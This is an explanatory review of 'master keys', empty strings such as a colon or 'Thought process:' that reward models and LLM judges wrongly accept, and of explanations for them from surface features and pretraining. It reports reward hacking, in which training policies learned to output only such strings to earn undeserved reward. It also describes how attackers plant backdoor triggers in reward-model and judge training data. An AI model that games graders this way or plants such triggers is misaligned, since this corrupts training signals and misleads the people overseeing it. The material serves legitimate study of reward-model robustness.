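# Why reward models trained on clean data accept meaningless answers

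## What master keys are and what has been measured

A reward model grades the responses that another model, called the policy, writes to prompts during training. Each grade is a score or verdict that serves as the reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly graded responses more likely. Developers use reward models when no simple program can tell a good response from a bad one. However, the policy learns to produce whatever gets a high grade, even when the grade is undeserved.

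In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that language models widely used as graders were marking responses as correct that contained no answer, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". They named these strings master keys. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted the strings in the models' training data, and researchers still disagree about where master keys come from.

### How a reward model arrives at a grade

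A scalar reward model outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which developers attach a small linear layer to a language model that has already been pretrained and perhaps instruction-tuned. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the response into the score.

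The training material consists of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

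The second form follows from the first on dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$. Training then makes the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two responses get equal scores, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The loss drops to about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by two, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

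The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every loss unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero falls on the scale, as *OR Else* (2026) notes of a reward model with this loss. A scalar reward model therefore has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable responses. To show that a string is a master key for such a model, one has to show that, on many prompts, it outscores real answers to the same prompt.

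A generative judge is a language model that receives a question, a reference answer (the known correct answer) and a response, and writes a verdict such as YES or NO. The training program converts YES into a reward of 1 and NO into a reward of 0. Trainers use such judges because fixed rules can reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics recognised on average only 86% of correct answers, since a rule that compares notation can treat 0.5π and 90° as different angles.

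Some generative judges are trained specifically on graded examples. Others are ordinary chat models prompted to act as judges, so their "clean data" are just the data used to train a general-purpose model. Zhao and colleagues gave chat models the question, the response and the reference answer, and instructed them to compare only the final answers and to output NO if the solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". A response consisting only of a colon should therefore always get a NO.

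### Master keys, biases and backdoors

A master key is a response with no useful content that a judge accepts on many unrelated questions. Some keys are bare symbols. Others are reasoning openers, words that normally begin a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The measure of a key's strength is the false positive rate, the share of questions on which a judge accepts a response that is not correct. For a judge $J$, a key $k$ and a benchmark $D$ of questions $q$ with reference answers $a^*$, it is

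$$\mathrm{FPR}_J(k) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,\,a^*) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[J(q, a^*, k) = \text{YES}\big].$$

The test gives the reward model the same string every time. Because the string contains no answer, every YES is an error, so nobody has to check the verdicts by hand.

A master key replaces the answer, whereas the ordinary biases of reward models affect how they rank responses that all contain one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured several ordinary biases in five scalar reward models, some of them among the best available. One effect was large: when they put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy at preferring correct answers over incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a bias strong enough to outweigh correctness altogether might produce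 a master key, and one explanation for master keys is that this happened.

A planted backdoor resembles a master key more closely. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes how an attacker can plant one. The attacker takes ordinary training examples, inserts a trigger such as a fixed sentence into a response, labels that response as preferred, and mixes the altered examples in with the rest. The trained reward model ranks normal responses correctly but favours any response that contains the trigger. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a one-token trigger in only 1% of a judge's training data and tripled the score the judge gave to the attacker's model.

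A planted trigger and a master key can look the same from outside, because in both cases a fixed string produces a favourable verdict. Only the planted trigger requires someone with access to the training data. Research on image and text classifiers had already found triggers that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022) searched 56 models that ordinary developers had trained on clean data by standard methods and found 315 such triggers, which they call natural backdoors. In one case, inserting the word "tomatoes" reversed a sentiment classifier's verdict on 90% of test reviews. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) applies the same idea to models of program code.

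A natural backdoor in this sense must leave a human reader's view of the input unchanged. The film review with "tomatoes" in it is still plainly favourable. Master keys do not quite fit that definition, because the key is the whole response and there is no underlying content for the judge to misread. But as with natural backdoors, one fixed string works on most inputs without anyone having planted it. Trigger-like behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises the same worry about software that scans models for backdoors, which may flag a clean model because of a naturally occurring weakness.

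### What "unpoisoned" does not rule out

A reward model is unpoisoned if nobody deliberately inserted a trigger into its training data. For most of the judges discussed here, we can only infer this, because outsiders cannot inspect all the training data behind a Qwen, LLaMA, GPT or Claude model. The inference is a good one because the same ordinary phrases work on models from four different companies, and it is very unlikely that a single saboteur poisoned them all.

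Data described as clean can still have unreliable labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under time pressure and sometimes under ambiguity, so two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Labels can also be systematically biased. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are chosen more often than they should be, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the preferred label without making the response better.

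A clean training set does not guarantee an accurate reward model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), a study of planted triggers, includes for comparison a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained without poisoned examples, which agreed with the human label on 73% of clean test pairs. Sometimes the labels come from a model instead of people. Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts master keys most of the time, labeled one published set of 160,000 graded responses for training judges. A reward model also starts with whatever its base model learned in pretraining, before any training on grading data. An unpoisoned reward model can have any of these imperfections, and most explanations of master keys start from one of them.

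### The training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem during an ordinary training run. The policy was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family about ten times the size. The policy wrote four responses to each of 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset and received a reward when the judge accepted a response. The training algorithm was plain REINFORCE, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

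The policy stopped answering questions. When the researchers then gave it 5,000 new questions from the same collection, 94.26% of its outputs were only "Thought Process:" and another 3% were only "Let's solve this problem step by step." These two phrases and eleven minor variants, such as "To solve this problem, follow these steps:", made up more than 99% of its outputs. The judge accepted about 90% of them, so the policy would have looked excellent to a trainer who watched only the reward.

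Huang and colleagues had independently found the same kind of failure in a different judge, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to verify mathematical answers and used alongside a rule-based checker. After about 450 training iterations the reward rose sharply, while the grades that GPT-4o gave the same responses as an outside check fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to output either a single character such as "{" or a long run of random characters. This judge writes out its reasoning, and in one published case it filled in the missing answer itself. The question asked for a sum equal to 0.3 and the response was "{", but the judge described the response as a set containing the single element 0.3 and marked it equivalent to the reference answer.

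Such collapses show that the keys matter in practice, but they are a poor way to count them, because a policy can exploit only the strings it happens to write. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define a string's exposure as $N \cdot p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of responses the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the probability that it produces the string, and FPR is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. This is the average number of rewards the string earns per step. In all 12 of their main runs in which a policy exploited the judge, the string with the highest exposure was the first to take over. Their starting policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, hardly ever produced such strings unprompted, doing so 19 times in 174,760 responses. Left alone, it found no loophole within 300 steps, even against a highly vulnerable judge. A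 run that ends well therefore does not show that the judge is sound, and learning which strings a judge accepts requires testing them on it directly.

### The main test

Zhao and colleagues tested ten keys on twelve judges, using five benchmarks with 18,252 questions in total. The keys were a blank response, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", the word "Solution", and its counterparts in Chinese (解), Japanese (かいせつ) and Spanish ("Respuesta"). Two of the benchmarks cover general reasoning across many subjects. The other three are mathematical. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains harder competition-style problems, and the last contains questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a selective contest for school students, from 1983 to 2024. Seven of the judges were general-purpose chat models.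 The other five were trained specifically as judges, and two of those were the researchers' own repaired models, called Master-RM. Every judge was generative, so the results don't directly show how scalar reward models respond to the keys.

The table lists false positive rates in per cent for five of the chat models. The overall average covers all ten keys and weights the five benchmarks equally. The worst case is the highest rate for any one key on any one benchmark. The last three columns are averages over the ten keys on the mathematical benchmarks.

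| Judge | Overall average | Worst case | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |

Meta's LLaMA3-70B did worst on a blank response, which it accepted as the correct answer to 95.1% of the AIME questions. The commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) and Anthropic (Claude 4) did much better on average, but each accepted at least one key on more than a third of the questions in some benchmark. GPT-4o and o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." that often on GSM8K, and Claude 4 accepted the blank response that often on MATH.

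Developers have since replaced these 2025 models with much stronger ones, but some of the problem remains. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepts essentially one of the fourteen strings they tried.

The rates also depend on the prompt. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, on 471 mathematics problems, and found that it accepted bare symbols only 0.4% of the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 78.6% for a full stop on MATH. The problems and the exact set of symbols differed, but the prompts differed more. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues used a prompt that left out the question and told the model to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question sharply lowered the rates in their own tests. A figure such as 66.8% therefore describes a model together with its instructions rather than a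 fixed property of the model.

### What an explanation has to fit

The keys work across questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on at least 67% of the questions in each of the five benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to social science. Lucky matches between a key and particular reference answers cannot explain rates that high.

Master keys also work across languages, though less evenly. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.5% of questions, the Chinese version on 89.4%, the Spanish on 83.6% and the Japanese on 77.2%. A judge that had merely memorised an English phrase would not accept its translations this often. On the AIME questions, the same model accepted the Chinese version on 88.2%, but the Spanish on 27.7% and the Japanese on 12.9%. GPT-4o on GSM8K accepted the English word on 40.1% of questions and the Chinese on 25.0%, but the Spanish on 1.9% and the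 Japanese on 0.5%. The word's meaning seems to explain some of the effect across languages, and something more specific to the string must explain the rest.

A single judge's acceptance rates vary widely between benchmarks, and the pattern differs between judges. GPT-4o and o1 accepted keys most often on the easy problems of GSM8K and almost never on AIME, while Claude 4 averaged 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. Any explanation based on question difficulty has to account for this reversal between different companies' models. Rates can vary just as widely between keys for the same judge. General-Verifier, a small model trained specifically to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME questions and "Solution" on 0.1%.

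The rate at which models accept master keys does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found much the same pattern on every benchmark. Rates were lowest at 0.5 billion, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rates are weak evidence that it can recognize a meaningless answer, such as a lone colon, because its verdicts on ordinary responses agreed with GPT-4o's barely more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

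The rise in false positives at the largest size is harder to dismiss. The 7-billion and 72-billion models agreed with GPT-4o about equally well on ordinary responses, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.89, yet their average false positive rates on master keys were 12.6% and 66.8%. A judge that grades ordinary responses well can evidently still accept empty ones. The pattern with size does not hold for every model family, since the two LLaMA3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both accepted keys at very high rates (76.9% and 80.6%).

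There are five competing explanations for these facts. The first is that certain surface features accompany preferred answers in the training data, and the reward model learned to reward those features even when there is no answer. The second is that the keys work because of preferences for certain words and phrases that the base model learned in pretraining and that later training on judgments did not remove. The third is that the judge solves the question itself and compares its own solution with the reference answer, so its YES does not depend on the response. The fourth is that the judge follows the text it is grading as an instruction or accepts it as true, so words that promise a solution pass for one. The fifth is that the training data contain hardly any empty responses labelled "wrong", so the judge gives them its default verdict, the one it leans towards when a response provides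 no evidence either way. Zhao and colleagues built their Master-RM models by filling that gap with 20,000 solution openings labelled NO.

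## Surface features that accompany preferred answers

A preference label records which response won, but not why. If winning responses tend to share a superficial property, a reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding that property. According to the first explanation, master keys are an extreme result of this, earning reward for the property even though they contain no solution.

### Two paths to the reward

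Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw the problem as a causal graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Developers want a path to the reward from properties that make a response better, such as correctness. Ordinary training also allows a second path from surface properties that don't make it better, such as length or a flattering tone. Without that second path, changing only the length of a response would not change its score.

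The training loss cannot close the second path by itself. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, $r = aq + bs$, where $q$ is the quality of a response and $s$ is the amount of some surface feature. The loss on a preference pair depends only on

$$\Delta r = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s,$$

where $\Delta$ means the chosen response minus the rejected one. If the feature and quality always move together, so that $\Delta s = \Delta q$ in every pair, this becomes $(a+b)\,\Delta q$. A model with $a=1$ and $b=0$ then has exactly the same loss as a model with $a=0$ and $b=1$, which ignores quality altogether. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, reach a similar limit from the labellers' side. If every annotator responds to the same spurious factor, the data cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

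Real surface features follow quality only loosely, and Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what happens then. They analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with a reward implied by the policy's own probabilities in place of the score. Write $\Delta\phi$ for the list of feature differences in a pair and $\theta$ for the learned weights on those features. With DPO's scaling constant set to 1, the gradient for one pair is

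$$-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big)\,\Delta\phi .$$

At the start of training, $\Delta r$ is close to zero and the factor in front is about one half, so the first step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. A surface feature that is even slightly more common in chosen responses gains weight immediately.

Later training steps generally don't bring this weight back to zero. While the reward differences stay small, training settles where $\Sigma\theta = 2\mu$, with $\mu$ the average of $\Delta\phi$ and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. Moya and colleagues show that the surface weights in this solution are generally nonzero if the surface features are more common in chosen responses or correlate with quality. Collecting more pairs from the same source improves the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but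 doesn't change their true values, so the surface weights remain.

However, if labellers judged quality alone and the model could measure quality exactly, the contributions to the surface feature's weight would cancel, provided the feature and quality were not perfectly correlated. A spurious weight therefore requires either labellers who favour the feature or a model that cannot fully tell good answers from bad ones and gains from an extra clue. The second condition is easy to meet in mathematics, where a reward model that cannot check a long derivation can still detect that it is laid out like the correct ones.

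### How a mild preference can outweigh quality

Take pairs of equally good responses, and suppose that the one with an extra unit of some surface feature wins 65% of the time. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62 .$$

A quality advantage large enough to win 90% of the time adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the reward. If the reward is linear in the feature, five extra units add 3.1. If the response with worse content has those five extra units, it leads by 0.9, and the reward model gives it a 71% chance of winning. Based on content alone, the chance should be 10%.

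The arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that reward rises linearly with the number of bullet points or compliments. A scalar reward model's last layer is linear in the network's internal state, but that state need not be linear in those counts. If the responses in each training pair differ by at most one unit, the data contain no information about a difference of five, and the reward may level off. Some features can also occur only once, such as opening with "Thought process:". If that opening adds 0.62 to the reward, it cannot make up a deficit of 2.2. The arithmetic therefore suits properties that a policy can keep increasing, such as length, better than it suits most master keys.

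### Surface features in trained reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such weights in four scalar reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature while keeping the rest of the content. The model then rewrote the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair.

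The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with the human choices. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The vagueness result is the most relevant to master keys because a vague answer is missing some of its content, but the test does not show how the models judge answers with no content.

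Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used list formatting, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These pairs were not matched for quality, so the percentages cannot be used directly in the formula above, but they do show that the labels contained a correlation between these features and preferred answers that the models could learn.

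Imbalances in the training data explain the sizes of the effects less well. List formatting had a larger imbalance than jargon, yet the models were closest to human judgment on lists, disagreeing about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. Jargon's imbalance of 54.4% would justify only 0.18 points of reward, but the models were far from human judgment on it. Either training amplified a weak signal or part of the bias was already in the base model.

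Changing the data gives a more direct test than counting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the label, so the model learned that a response with the feature can be the worse one. After this extra training, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between models and people in how often they favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement on vagueness fell by 22.8 points. It rose by about four points for both list formatting and sycophancy, because the models had not been favouring those features more than people did and the new pairs made them favour the features too little.

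This shows that labels can change how much weight a reward model gives a feature. It is weaker evidence about the source of the original weight, since enough examples against a feature should reduce its weight wherever that weight came from.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found surface preferences without deciding in advance which ones to look for. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, they trained a language model to write grading rubrics in plain English, and rewarded it when a judge following the rubric made the same choices as a given reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, the best rubrics favoured a confident, affirming tone and acceptance of the user's premise. They also valued concrete output highly, even when it contained minor inaccuracies. In another case, a reward model trained on people's ratings of web pages gave a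 higher score to the page with the better layout, even though that page's buttons were broken. The rubrics are only approximate descriptions, and reproduced about 76% of the choices made by the chat users' reward model.

### The creature words

The word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers comes closer to a trigger word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its use rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The increase was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions.

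OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with these words. OpenAI had meant to reward playful language and had unknowingly rewarded the habit of using these words that came with it.

The habit then spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, and many examples containing the words ended up in the training data for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

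So an unpoisoned reward can favour a particular word that has nothing to do with quality. The case resembles a master key only in this respect. OpenAI compared complete outputs with each other, and its account gives no reason to think that the word "goblin" alone would have scored well. OpenAI also does not say whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs, so the case is stronger evidence that rewards can favour surface features by accident than that preference labels are the cause.

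### Removing a feature's influence

Blocking a shortcut that a reward model has learned should improve its judgments where the shortcut misleads and worsen them where the shortcut happens to favour the right answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, found this pattern for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They compared 500 Markdown responses with plain-text versions of them, selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the markup, and set those features to zero while the reward model scored new responses.

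They did this to six scalar reward models, all built on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the correct response higher.

| Responses compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one plain, incorrect one formatted | 46.2 | 53.5 |
| Both in the same format | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Correct one formatted, incorrect one plain | 88.1 | 83.0 |

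When formatting favoured the wrong answer, the models scored slightly below chance before the change and slightly above it afterwards. They were still about twenty points less accurate than on pairs with matching formats, so the ten features evidently do not account for the whole bias. The method also worked for another surface feature, politeness. Adding a few polite phrases to the rejected responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the corresponding features raised it to 66.0%.

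Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3 of the network, and suppressing features selected on one reward model also improved accuracy on the misleading pairs for the other five. Sun and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from representations these models share, rather than from accidents in the training of each one. This conclusion doesn't separate detecting Markdown from rewarding it. The shared base model very likely supplies the ability to detect Markdown, since the autoencoders came from that base model. But detection affects the score only when a reward model gives it weight, and the weights differed. Suppressing the transferred features raised one model's overall accuracy slightly and cut another's from 66.5% to 60.0%. Preference labels could still have taught the reward models to favor Markdown.

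A different remedy acts on the training data. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in surface features, and Moya and colleagues add ties to the preference data with the winner picked at random. If the model assigns a reward difference $m$ to such a pair, its average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=0$, where it equals 0.69. In the worked example, a tie whose responses differ by five units of the surface feature has $m=3.1$ and a loss of 1.59. The model can reduce that loss only by giving the feature less weight, because quality is the same on both sides.

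Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and a few other attributes did not, but they correlated with the better hotel in the training data. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Irrelevant attributes in the test | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the better hotel, as in training | 92.3 | 92.4 |
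| Mostly uninformative | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Favour the worse hotel | 64.2 | 86.7 |

The model trained only on ordinary pairs scored just as well on data like its training data, so a standard accuracy check would have missed the problem. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy on data with the correlation reversed stayed near 25% no matter how many ordinary pairs the researchers added. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised that accuracy to about 70%.

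The choice of ties matters too. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties on which an already trained model showed the largest reward differences. With the correlation reversed, 500 of these ties gave 92.1% accuracy on a hotel task, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. On a task where safe responses usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

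All of these tests use artificial correlations, so they show that preference training can produce spurious weights, but not how large those weights are in commercial reward models. Training on ties also requires someone who can recognise when two responses are equally good. One participant in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* accepts that if people can judge only whether a response looks good on careful inspection, ties cannot take the model beyond that standard.

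### Reasoning openers as marks of a good solution

A reward model can learn to score the bare words "Thought process:" highly even though no labeller would ever have preferred them to an answer. The phrase needs only to have appeared more often at the start of chosen responses than at the start of rejected ones. The model then scores responses higher when they contain the phrase, and nothing in the data trains it not to do so when no solution follows.

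On this account, an opener can beat a wrong answer by adding far less than five units to the score. Suppose correct content adds 1.1 and wrong content subtracts 1.1, which keeps the quality gap of 2.2, and the opener adds 0.62. If missing content counts as zero, the opener alone scores 0.62. It loses to a correct answer, at 1.1, but beats a wrong answer with the same opener, at −0.48. The opener would therefore be a master key only against wrong answers, and even that depends on counting missing content as zero, a value that ordinary preference pairs do not determine.

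Openers could become associated with chosen responses simply because of which model wrote those responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that neutral-looking preference data can pass on sycophancy from the models that generated it, and recommends that the chosen and rejected responses come from models with similar levels of sycophancy. The experiments covered only two model families and student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the same mechanism would work for stock phrases. If a stronger model wrote most of the chosen responses and habitually began with "Let's solve this problem step by step.", the phrase would predict which response was chosen even if no labeller cared about it.

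There is also evidence that much of what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones appears early in the text. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in each training pair after a fixed share of their length and trained reward models on what remained. With the Skywork pairs, a model trained on the first 40% of each response scored 76.4% on RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on full responses. This truncation raised accuracy on reasoning problems from 70.4% to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4%. A model trained on only the first quarter scored 69.9% overall. The pattern also held for responses written by people, where keeping the first quarter of the text lowered accuracy only from 70.1% to 67.1%.

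These results make it plausible that reward models learn a lot from the beginnings of responses, but a quarter of a response is much longer than an opener and may already contain the answer. In their most severe test, on another dataset, Qi and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each response, and accuracy averaged 70.5% instead of 88%. Showing that openers predict which response is preferred would require counting how often they occur in chosen and in rejected responses, which neither Qi and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Wrong solutions often begin exactly as right ones do. If an opener is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, it does not help predict the preferred response and should not affect the reward.

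If reward models give credit for surface features, the strings they accept should depend on what their training data contained. Some judges do accept certain strings far more often than others, which supports this explanation. General-Verifier, for instance, accepted "Thought process:" on most of the AIME questions and "Solution" on almost none. A difference that large is hard to explain by the meaning of the words alone.

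### Keys without a surface feature

The blank response is much harder to explain. LLaMA3-70B accepted it almost every time on AIME, although it contains no opener, formatting or tone for a judge to credit. A lone colon is only slightly easier to explain. Colons occur in well-organised answers, but one colon adds very little organisation, and a response with nothing else in it is unlikely ever to have been the chosen one in a preference pair. The best-known surface bias, a preference for length, should lead a model to give both responses some of its lowest scores.

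The explanation also fits scalar reward models best. It predicts that a feature will add something to the score and sometimes change which of two real answers scores higher, and researchers have repeatedly found such graded biases in these models. But the clearest master keys come from Zhao and colleagues, who found them in generative judges, including chat models that nobody had trained specifically to grade.

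Prompted chat models also have surface biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the more sycophantic response roughly 75 to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences, so preference labels may indirectly cause these biases, and the creature words show that a rewarded habit can spread well beyond its original setting. However, this training teaches a model which responses to write. It might explain why a chat model often begins its answers with "Let's solve this problem step by step.", but it does not by itself explain why the same model accepts that sentence as a match when its prompt includes the reference answer and instructions to compare only final answers.

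## Preferences inherited from the pretrained model

Preference labels explain only part of what reward models favour. With jargon, for example, the labels were only slightly imbalanced, but the trained models had a strong preference. The rest may come from the base model, which developers trained on trillions of words before using any preference data. According to the second explanation, the base model already favoured master keys, and the much smaller set of preference data failed to correct this.

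### How a preference can survive the labels

A scalar reward model computes the score $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the base model's internal state at the end of the response and $w$ holds the weights of the added layer. The gradient for $w$ has the same form as the one for surface features, but it uses the difference between the two responses' internal states instead of the difference between their features. Each update therefore moves $w$ only along differences between responses that occur in the data.

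Ordinary preference data contain few if any responses that consist of a lone colon, so the score of such a response depends on how the base model represents it. If the model's internal state after a colon resembles its state after a good answer, the colon scores well, even if no labeller ever judged one. Two base models can represent the same string differently, so reward models built on them can score it differently even when trained on identical labels.

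This argument is exact only if $h$ stays fixed. In practice, training usually adjusts the base model's weights too, so the labels can override the inherited preferences, though only experiments can show how often they do.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences using exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete response to a prompt. They gave ten public scalar reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. The tokens include word fragments, emoji and pieces of program code, so the search covers answers that nobody would think to test.

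The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, building one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

Across all ten models, the choice of base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. This effect nearly vanished when Christian and colleagues included each model's rank on the RewardBench leaderboard in the analysis. Leaderboard rank had a coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for base model. But the three highest-ranked models were all built on Gemma, so ten models are too few to separate the two influences.

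The search also showed that the models tended to give higher scores to words that are more frequent in English, even when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Frequent words are also more positive on average, which might explain the result for positive questions. After the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the base model's knowledge of which words are common carries over into the reward. This matters for master keys because colons, full stops and stock openers are very common strings.

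### The same split in reward models and base models

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. It used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers scored these words with ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

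When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were of medium size (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about four tenths of a standard deviation between the averages). They also appeared among the highest scores, which influence a policy most. On average, a Gemma model's ten best-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

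The researchers then looked for the same split in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each word as an answer to the same questions. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the split, so it already existed by the end of pretraining.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

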